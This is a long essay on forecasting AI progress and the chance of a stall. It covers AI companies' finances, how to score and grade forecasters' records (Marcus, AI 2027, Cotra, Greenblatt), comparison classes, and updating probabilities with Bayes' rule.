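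A prospectus, which a company publishes before an IPO, contains similar figures. In its prospectus, Anthropic reported an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and computing contracts totaling about $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Anthropic also warned that it might need more financing "sooner than expected", but this is weak evidence that it will fail, because lawyers put similar warnings in most prospectuses.

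OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*) and now plans to list in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's prospectus became public 24 days before its shares began trading, so if OpenAI keeps to its timetable, anyone will be able to check its cash before Mallaby's deadline. A further delay would be mildly bad news, but a weak stock market or another safety pause could also cause one.

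Other companies' filings can fill some of the gaps in what is known about a private developer's finances. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors traced a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, and the details are scattered across four companies' filings. But a deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears only in a press release, so a total based on filings will probably be too low.

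### How a stall and a loss of funding could cause each other

Investors who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion are paying for growth. The company expects its revenue to rise tenfold by 2030. If its models stopped improving, rivals would catch up and push prices down, and that growth would look much less likely. Anthropic accepts that it faces this danger too. On Zvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its research.

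A loss of funding could slow progress, though cheaper chips and better algorithms would probably prevent a stall. The effect on frontier AI depends on how many developers run short of money. If OpenAI alone failed, Mallaby expects its chipmakers and data-centre builders to urgently seek new customers. Rivals could then buy computing cheaply, and progress might hardly slow.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance to a stall in the next two years and a 5% chance to OpenAI running out of money in the same period. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.75%. But if a stall would raise the chance of OpenAI running out of money to 20%, the chance of both is 3%, four times as high. With these numbers, news that OpenAI had run out of money should raise the forecaster's probability of a stall from 15% to 60%.

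That 60% depends heavily on the assumed 20%, and on not knowing why the money ran out. A rise in interest rates could reduce funding while the technology kept improving. A safety pause could delay both new models and an IPO, and Altman cited safety concerns as his reason for not listing in 2026.

Commentators can easily count the same evidence twice. They take OpenAI's trouble raising money as a sign that AI is stalling, then give the stall as a reason nobody will fund OpenAI. Its trouble raising the latest round is weak evidence of a stall, because Anthropic, which sells much the same technology, raised more than $100 billion in November.

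## Checking the forecaster's record

Arguments and data can leave a forecast open, as they left the question of OpenAI's solvency in December 2026. The forecaster's past accuracy then becomes useful evidence, because someone whose 80% forecasts have come true about 80% of the time deserves more trust than someone who has mostly been wrong. To check a record:

1. Collect every dated forecast the person made in some period, including the ones nobody remembers. Forecasters like to quote their successes, and their critics like to quote the failures.
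2. Decide how to judge each forecast before looking up what happened.
3. Compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as "the trend continues" or "nothing changes".
4. Have someone other than the forecaster do the grading.

The right baseline for judging a forecaster depends on the question. A forecast of "nothing changes" is hard to beat on whether chatbots will still make things up next year. Benchmark scores have kept rising, so a forecast that the trend will continue is a fairer baseline for them than "nothing changes", which is easy to beat.

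The annual State of AI Report keeps an unusually good record of its forecasts. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 it has graded since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the report grades its own forecasts, sometimes generously. In 2021 it predicted that a small model would match the best score on an image-recognition test with a tenth of the parameters. It recorded a hit when a Google model scored 89.53%, below the record of 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. The report also gives no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48% hits is a good result, because that depends on how likely the predicted events were.

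### The Brier score

If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the penalty is

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average penalty over all the forecasts, so lower is better.

| Stated probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

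Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

Suppose a forecaster always states probability p for events that in fact happen a fraction q of the time. The average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The q(1 − q) part reflects how unpredictable the events are, and the forecaster can't reduce it by changing p. The (p − q)² part is the penalty for bad calibration. It disappears only when p equals q, so exaggerating worsens the forecaster's score in the long run. If the events happen 70% of the time, always saying 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while always saying 100% gives 0.30.

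A good forecaster is well calibrated and can also tell likely claims from unlikely ones, an ability researchers call discrimination or resolution. Suppose five of ten claims about AI come true. A forecaster who gives each claim a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another gives 80% to five claims, four of which come true, and 20% to the other five, one of which comes true. She is just as well calibrated but scores 0.16 because she discriminates better.

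### What ten forecasts can show

Ten forecasts are very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. If one forecaster is right 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, the weaker one will still get eight or more of ten independent forecasts right about 17% of the time, and the stronger one will get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. The stronger forecaster is only 2.5 times as likely as the weaker one to get exactly eight out of ten right, but over 9,000 times as likely to get exactly 80 out of 100 right.

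Forecasts about AI are rarely independent. One new training method, such as the reasoning training of 2024, can prove several pessimistic forecasts wrong in the same year. Ten forecasts about a single year may therefore provide no more evidence than three or four independent ones.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected enough forecasts to avoid this problem. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he spent 20 years gathering 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years of experience in their fields. He asked them about subjects inside and outside their specialities. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and most questions resolved within one, three or five years.

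The experts were badly overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. By the formula above, those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, the same score the experts would have received for saying 50% each time. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened.

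Simple rules that extended the recent past into the future beat the experts, and better statistical models beat them by a wide margin (Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). This is a good reason to compare any forecast of a stall with a plain extrapolation.

Reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts in the study did, according to *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper by Tetlock and co-authors. People often retell the study as proof that experts know nothing. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, for instance, says that many experts struggle to beat a "dart-throwing chimp". The study covered politics and economics, so its percentages may not carry over to AI.

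The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they believed. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. The foxes were better calibrated, better at discrimination, and readier to change their minds. Collins reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that after a surprise the foxes moved about 59% as far as they should have, and the hedgehogs only 19%. If the evidence called for a drop from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have gone to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to about 72%.

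Tetlock also noticed how people avoid admitting that a forecast was wrong. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, he describes supporters of the Iraq war who said the missing weapons would still turn up, or that overestimating Saddam Hussein's arsenal had been the right mistake to make. Someone who forecast a stall in AI progress can likewise say the stall is only late, and someone who forecast human-level AI can say it is nearly here. Either might eventually be right, but a forecast that gave a date has failed once that date passes without the predicted event.

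Forecasters can improve, so a poor record from ten years ago shouldn't count against them forever. In a later tournament, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best performers together all improved calibration and resolution.

### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

Marcus is a good case to practice on because he makes many dated predictions and reviews them in public. In March 2024 he posted seven predictions for the year. At the end of the year he judged them all "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for OpenAI's o3.

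He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, for a critique. Habryka turned each prediction into its opposite and asked which version described 2024 better.

| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's score | Habryka's main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | More than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models arrived |
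| Price wars | 1 | Prices fell, though the prediction was vague |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | Competition was strong, but the leaders stayed the same |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Plainly correct |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Nearly every company was trying to adopt AI |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia's profits were huge, and few companies shared the gains |

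That makes 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought that 4 would also be reasonable and that 5 would be a stretch.

Marcus called the review uncharitable and accused Habryka of motivated reasoning. He said that predicting 7–10 such models was bold when only a few existed, that Habryka had invented his own definition of profits, and that companies trying out AI does not count as adoption. He was most annoyed about GPT-5, saying he got no credit for making a risky prediction when almost everyone expected the model soon.

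Marcus has a strong case on GPT-5. In January 2024, one prediction market gave a 76% chance that it would appear by the end of the year, and in May the median forecast was still December. It did not appear that year. If Marcus had put the chance at 20%, his penalty would have been 0.04, compared with 0.58 for the market's January forecast. Hardly any of his other predictions were so clearly better than a named opponent's.

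Marcus's main prediction was "no massive advance", with "no GPT-5" in brackets. He was right about GPT-5 but probably wrong about the main prediction, because by the end of 2024 o1 had covered about two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale.

Habryka's method also has a weakness, because the result depends on how the grader words the opposite. He reversed "modest" adoption into adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history, which leaves out everything between modest and record-breaking. The two men may also have read the prediction differently, since "modest lasting adoption" could mean that adoption would be modest and would last, or that only a modest part of it would last. Companies were experimenting in 2024, but nobody could know by December how much of the adoption would last.

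Giving half marks for the advance, adoption and profits, and keeping Habryka's other scores, produces a total of 4.65 out of 7, which is respectable for predictions with so many parts. But the total doesn't measure skill, because an easy prediction earns as much as a risky one. "No robust solution to hallucinations" earns a full point, although anyone who assumed that nothing would change would have predicted it too.

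### Marcus's predictions for 2025

Marcus claimed that sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 had come true. That count leaves out the other eight predictions on his list, six at medium confidence and two at low confidence. One of the medium-confidence predictions was that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in the spring to $500 billion in October. A calibrated forecaster should miss some medium-confidence predictions, but readers can't check his calibration if the count excludes them.

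Most of the seventeen predictions were also very safe. Nine were that something "will continue" or "continue to be" a problem: small profits, weak American regulation, unreliability, hallucinations, reasoning errors, early product previews, limits on driverless cars, copyright lawsuits and high power consumption. Others were that AI wouldn't replace many radiologists or a tenth of the workforce within the year. A reader with no special knowledge who gave each of the seventeen a 95% chance would have expected about 16 to be correct.

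A few predictions were too vague to grade. For example, one embarrassing error is enough to satisfy the prediction that the "lack of reliability will continue to haunt generative AI", so it would come true in almost any year.

The best of the seventeen forecasts was that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list Marcus had agreed on with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher he had a bet with. It had a number and a date, and somebody disagreed with it. Jessica Taylor, an outsider who reviews public AI forecasts every year, judged it correct (*2025 in AI predictions*) because AI could perhaps do the reading-comprehension task but not any four of the tasks.

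The safe predictions have some value when they contradict someone else's forecast. In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus predicted the opposite with high confidence, and Taylor marks Musk's forecast as mostly false. Marcus also got at least one thing right that a forecast of "nothing changes" would have missed. In December 2022 he predicted deaths associated with chatbots, and by his account the first came in 2023.

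His record is decent evidence about whether a known flaw of AI will still exist in a year. It is much weaker evidence about when progress will stop, because he has rarely made dated predictions about its pace, and the clearest one, about a massive advance in 2024, went badly.

His list for 2026 has the same mixture. Marcus predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble, but added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026 can't count against the prediction. His forecast that his 2026 predictions would do worse than those for 2025, because the field had become more open to new ideas, is unusually modest and easy to check.

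### AI 2027 and the optimists

The AI Futures Project published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, with many numerical predictions for specific dates. In February 2026, two of the scenario's authors graded the predictions for 2025. The project's report, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, concludes that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as forecast.

The individual results vary a lot:

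- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.
- Valuations of $500 billion came in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the forecast pace according to the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph it had published, which contained an error.

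The 65% also depends on how the graders averaged the results. They averaged within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about compute, where progress was mostly on schedule. To their credit, the graders chose the lower figure and explained why. But a grader who hadn't chosen a method in advance could have reported anything from 58% to 84%.

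They graded most of their qualitative predictions as on pace, but these predictions deserve less weight. They admit that some were easy, and one long passage about how companies train and test their models was already true when they published it.

At 65% of the forecast pace, progress that the scenario expected in 12 months takes about 18. The forecast was too fast, and the forecasters say their own timelines grew longer during 2025. But this is not a stall, since two-thirds of an extremely fast pace is still fast.

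Amodei's forecast that AI would soon be writing 90% of code did worse. Redwood Research and Taylor both judge that it failed. Taylor calls it false "in the relevant sense" and says the number of lines is the wrong thing to count. A defender can still argue that AI wrote 90% of the lines somewhere, which is why the measure should be chosen before the outcome is known. If "will" meant he was 90% confident, his Brier score for this forecast is 0.81.

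Other optimists in Taylor's collection were also wrong. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. The forecast was bad, but because it stated a probability, its penalty is only 0.36, less than half of Amodei's.

Most of the forecasts about 2025 that Taylor graded overestimated AI. She warns that this is partly a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect AI to be impressive. She also marks one of her own forecasts as an underestimate. In 2023 she expected language models to still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle in 2025, but reasoning models could solve it by then.

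### Surveys and panels

A survey can avoid this selection by asking everyone the same questions. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast 2025, and 421 replied. Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Scores in the table are percentages except for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced after some people had answered.

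| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24 | 40 | 40.7 |

On the four percentage scales, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average, while a forecast of a complete stall would have missed by about 30. The two errors were close only on SWE-bench, where the stall forecast would have missed by 9 points and the median missed by 7. AI 2027 had also been much too optimistic about SWE-bench.

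The forecasters did worse on other questions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was around $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the miss, because their forecast was roughly triple the starting figure, and tripling the correct one gives $19.2 billion.

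The forecasters also gave median probabilities of 60% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

These people were hardly a neutral sample, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Yet they overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, and those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest. So forecasters' views about the distant future may be a poor guide to the accuracy of their one-year forecasts.

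The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts. Taylor lists some of its forecasts for 2030, including that AI's share of American electricity use will grow from 1% to 7% and that the share of working hours involving AI will grow from 2% to 18%. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but in 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

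The institute's admission is credible because it had strong reason to defend its panel. Anyone who uses the panel's median as a starting point should adjust for the error it admitted, mainly on benchmark questions. Accuracy on one kind of question doesn't guarantee accuracy on another, since the AI Digest group forecast benchmarks well and revenue badly.

### Five limits for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave a good example of how to forecast AI's limits. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance each of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance each. In a later post on the blog (2026), she scored all ten early, as they stood on 13 August.

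| Area | Probably yes (80%) | Status | Probably no (20%) | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass at a festival | Not done |
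| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as a classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

The mathematics paper is a disputed case. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She counts the limit as beaten "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

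She gave each limit a 20% chance of falling, so one in five should fall. If the mathematics paper is the only one to fall by the end of December, her Brier score on the limits will be 0.16. If a second falls, it will be 0.28, worse than saying 50% every time. A second could easily fall, since she said in August that she wouldn't be very surprised if AI managed the festival film before the end of the year. Across all ten tasks, she estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

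Unlike the claim that "AI is hitting a wall", each of Cotra's limits has a task, a date and a probability, so a reader could learn something if one turned out to be wrong. The wedding forecast is especially informative because planning a wedding takes months of reliable work with real people, and she thinks agents' weak judgment and reliability would hurt them most there.

Her list also has flaws. Some items depend on her own taste, such as whether a game is as good as one she admires. She graded the forecasts herself, with help from two AI models. One question also changed slightly between the posts. In January the AI had to match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, but in August it had to match a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is probably easier. The agents fell well short of both, so the change didn't affect the grade, but a grader should always use the original wording.

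Cotra's wider record is good but uneven. She came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, despite being too optimistic about most of the benchmarks and predicting only about $17 billion of revenue. Her earlier model of AI timelines had a much larger error. It came close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%, according to a retrospective quoted by a reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to about a fourfold improvement, and 200% a year to more than 200-fold.

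### Incentives

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that experts who want media attention should be strident and claim to know more than they do. A guest who announces that AI is finished, or that it will take every office job in two years, is more entertaining on television than one who gives a slowdown a 25% chance.

Both sides of the argument about AI have other reasons to exaggerate. Marcus had 50,000 newsletter subscribers at the start of 2025, and many of them presumably came for his scepticism. Anthropic has sold shares at a price based on expectations of very fast growth, so it gains when people believe Amodei's forecasts. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI may find it easier to raise money if the danger looks close.

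These incentives are a good reason to check a claim. If someone would predict a collapse whatever the evidence, their prediction isn't evidence for or against one. Any data they offer are as reliable as the same data would be from anyone else. Marcus was right about the tasks on Brundage's list, though he gains from scepticism. AI companies gain from predictions of rapid growth, and their 2025 revenue was still nearly twice what a group of enthusiasts had expected.

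Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve extra weight. The AI Futures Project gained little by reporting that events were moving more slowly than its scenario predicted, and Marcus gained nothing by conceding that he had been wrong about investors. A bet is informative for a similar reason, because people expect to lose money by backing something they don't believe, but it shows only that the forecaster is sincere. The programmer Victor Taelin said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have human-level AI, by a definition based on proving theorems, before the end of 2025, a prediction that Taylor marks as false.

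## Setting a probability, updating it and publishing it

Someone who has checked the claim, the arguments, the data and the forecaster still has to choose a probability. A good way is to start from how often similar things have happened, then adjust for the evidence about this case. Neither step is exact, but both are easy to write down, so other people can see where they disagree.

### Choosing a comparison class

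The starting number depends on what counts as similar. One comparison class is past forecasts of a stall in deep learning. Three well-known ones, from March 2022, November 2024 and August 2025, are now more than a year old, and frontier progress didn't go flat within a year of any of them. Three cases are too few to justify a probability of zero. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance at

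(s + 1) / (n + 2),

where the event happened s times in n cases. Here that gives 1/5, or 20%. A forecaster could also count years instead of forecasts. METR's time horizon series covers about seven years, none of them flat, which gives 1/9, or 11%.

Earlier AI booms are another reference class. By the usual dating, the first ran from 1956 to about 1974 and the second from about 1980 to 1987. Both ended in an "AI winter", when funding and interest collapsed. The current boom began around 2012, so there have been two endings in about 39 boom years, or 5% a year. The same history sounds much worse when described as "every previous boom ended".

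A third class is technology in general. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from beer to DNA sequencing. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A year passes without improvement when the shock outweighs the trend. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the chance of that is

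1 − Φ(|μ| / K),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their estimates for transistors are μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24, so a flat year has a chance of about 2%. The same calculation gives 3% for hard disks, 12% for memory chips and 16% for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, and by Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, one whose cost falls by about 10% a year has a 15% chance of a flat year.

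The study dropped 13 of its 66 technologies because the data showed no clear improvement. That makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster also wants to know whether AI will keep improving. If each of the 13 has a 50% chance of a flat year and each of the others has a 15% chance, the average across all 66 is about 22%.

| Comparison class | Record | Rough chance of a stall in the next year |
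| --- | --- | --- |
| Stall forecasts about deep learning | None of 3 came true within a year | 20% |
| Years in METR's series | None of 7 was flat | 11% |
| AI booms | 2 ended in about 39 boom years | 5% |
| Technologies that are getting cheaper | Costs typically fall 10% a year | 15% |
| All 66 technologies | 13 showed no clear improvement | 22% |

None of these classes fits well. AI winters were collapses in funding, and nobody measured them on a scale of capability. The technology figures measure costs, and some of the flat years behind them were only bad years for prices. The 20% comes almost entirely from Laplace's correction, since none of the three forecasts came true. Still, anything from 5% to 22% is a defensible starting point, and a forecaster who starts at 1% or 60% should explain why AI is so unusual.

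The probability also depends on the length of the period. If shocks are independent, the typical technology's 15% chance of no improvement over one year falls to 7% over two years and 1% over five. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes long periods without improvement more likely than they would be if shocks were independent.

### What failed stall forecasts can show

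Repeated failed forecasts of a stall should make people more sceptical of the next one, but only up to a point. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two views, one that the chance of a stall is 5% every year and the other that it is 30%. The forecaster's estimate for next year is then 17.5%. Three years without a stall are much more likely if the first view is right, so its weight rises to 71% and the estimate for the following year falls to 12%. After ten years without a stall, the estimate is 6%. It can never fall below 5%, because that is the risk under the more optimistic view.

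Frontier training costs far more in 2026 than it did in 2019, so a record from the earlier years may understate the current risk. Even a long trend may not continue. Solar panels had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980, yet Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Forecasters' recent errors are another reason to be sceptical of stall forecasts. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. These errors justify only a modest reduction in the probability of a stall,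 because all four groups were forecasting the same period and their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

### Bayes' rule

The next step is to adjust the starting number as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 15% probability is odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. The rule is

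new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The probability of the claim equals its odds divided by one plus its odds.

Suppose a forecaster initially puts the chance of a stall within a year at 15%. A leading developer then launches a flagship model that disappoints users and the press. Two months later, another developer's model scores exactly on trend. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

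| Evidence | Chance of seeing it in a stall | Chance of seeing it otherwise | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | – | – | – | 0.176 | 15% |
| Disappointing launch | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.353 | 26% |
| On-trend score | 20% | 80% | 1/4 | 0.088 | 8% |

The disappointing launch has a ratio of only 2 because launches often disappoint even when nothing is wrong with the technology. The launch would need a ratio of nearly 6 to move the forecaster from 15% to 50%.

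The ratio for the on-trend score is easier to justify. In the earlier ECI example, a record two months after the last one should be 2.5 points higher on the old trend, with a typical scatter of 1.5 points. In a stall it should be no higher. If the scatter is normally distributed, a score exactly on trend is 4.0 times as likely under the old trend as it is if progress has stopped, but only 1.4 times as likely as it is if the pace has halved. The score is also weaker evidence against a stall that might begin next spring than against one that has already begun.

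Statistical alarms are often weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a program detects 90% of real stalls but also raises a false alarm in 38% of periods when nothing has changed, the average rate that Ho and colleagues found for their own method. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.38, or about 2.4, and raises a forecaster's probability of a stall from 15% to only about 29%. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, lowering the probability from 15% to about 3%, because the program misses only 10% of real stalls.

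Bayes' rule can't change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, however strong the evidence. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. He was presumably exaggerating, but a forecaster who means "very unlikely" should write 1% or 0.1%.

### GPT-5 as evidence

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many people expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford judged the model a small step in intelligence and thought the recent shocks had come from OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. Ho and colleagues' scores support him. On their scale, o3 had already covered 87% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so OpenAI had delivered most of the improvement under other names. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes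 GPT-5 as exactly on trend but a massive flop in the public imagination.

In the worked case, GPT-5 therefore provided both kinds of evidence, a disappointing reception and an on-trend score. Someone who began at 15% should have ended at about 8%. The right figure may be lower, because the score alone would take 15% to 4%, and the reception adds little once the score is known, since both concern the same model.

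In response to the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He therefore treated the evidence as about 1.9 times as likely if full automation was not coming by 2029 as if it was. For 2033, the ratio was only 1.2.

He thought that for full automation by 2029, AI would probably have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. That would require METR's time horizon to double every 96 days, but he expected it to take about 170 days to double. Once AI could complete those tasks, he expected at least another year before it could do all research engineering, and roughly three to eighteen months more before it could do the rest of AI research.

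Greenblatt also took the year's results as evidence against a stall, because growth at or above the usual rate made it less likely that AI had neared the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4. He lowered his probabilities for both extremes based on the same data, since steady growth fits neither very well. He still considered slower progress plausible, partly because pre-training seemed to be producing smaller gains than before.

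A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to one model, suggesting that OpenAI might have wanted a model that was cheap to serve rather than the most impressive one it could build. That is a good objection to reading much into the launch, because a developer with that aim is likely to release a disappointing model even when progress is fine. Greenblatt replied that most of his update came from the rest of 2025, and that the launch had only prompted him to write it up.

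Other people drew broader conclusions. Marcus wrote, fairly, that GPT-5 was underwhelming and hadn't solved hallucinations, but he also suggested that scaling had reached diminishing returns. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Wiblin himself made a video explaining why experts had come to expect human-level AI later, and he calls it possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

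By the time it came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, and Karpathy was describing the new agents as a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin thinks the change came from models becoming less likely to fail at each step of a long task, not from a breakthrough. If a task has 100 steps and one failure ruins it, raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step increases the chance of finishing from 37% to 90%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a year of no progress followed by a sudden jump.

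Frontier models' scores did not stall over the following 15 months. The longest time horizon METR measured rose from about three hours to about a working week, on a revised set of tasks.

Greenblatt changed his forecast again in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, slightly above his original forecast. Two generations of models in a row had beaten his expectations. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the AI could easily check its own work. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times METR's figures, and now thought they were around 20 times those figures. He also listed evidence on the other side, mainly that models' judgment was still poor and improving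 more slowly than their other abilities.

His reduction in August 2025 was still reasonable. He had given real weight to a burst of very fast progress that year, and it hadn't come. His expected doubling time of 170 days turned out to be much too long, and readers can see that only because he published it. Others mistakenly treated the absence of such a burst as the beginning of a stall.

### Common errors in updating

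People often count one piece of evidence several times. Suppose an employee leaks that a new model has disappointed its developer, and ten outlets write about it. If the leak has a likelihood ratio of 2, it should raise a forecaster's probability from 15% to 26%. Treating the ten articles as independent would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and produce 99%. A report from a second newsroom with its own source adds evidence, but less than the first. If its likelihood ratio is 1.3 given the first report, the probability rises from 26% to 31%.

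Optimists make the same mistake when they count dozens of posts about one record score as separate evidence. Expert opinion can overlap too. Wiblin recalls that in late 2025 one series of podcast interviews dominated the industry's thinking about what AI still lacked. Someone who had listened to all the guests hadn't heard several independent assessments.

Another error is to count only the evidence that supports one's view. Suppose a forecaster starts at 15%, then sees three disappointing launches and three on-trend scores. Using the ratios from the worked case, counting only the launches raises the probability to 59%, while counting only the scores lowers it to 0.3%. Counting all six gives 2%, if they are independent.

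Forecasters can check their reasoning by writing down in advance how each possible result would change the forecast. In the worked case, the forecaster is at 26% after the disappointing launch. An on-trend score would lower that to 8%, and a below-trend score would raise it to 59%. The forecaster should give the first result a probability of 64% and the second 36%. The average of 8% and 59%, weighted by those probabilities, is 26%, and under Bayes' rule this average always equals the current forecast. Someone who would become more confident after every result they can imagine is not using Bayes' rule. Forecasters also shouldn't expect their forecasts to drift in a known direction, so Greenblatt's return to roughly his old number isn't a sign of carelessness.

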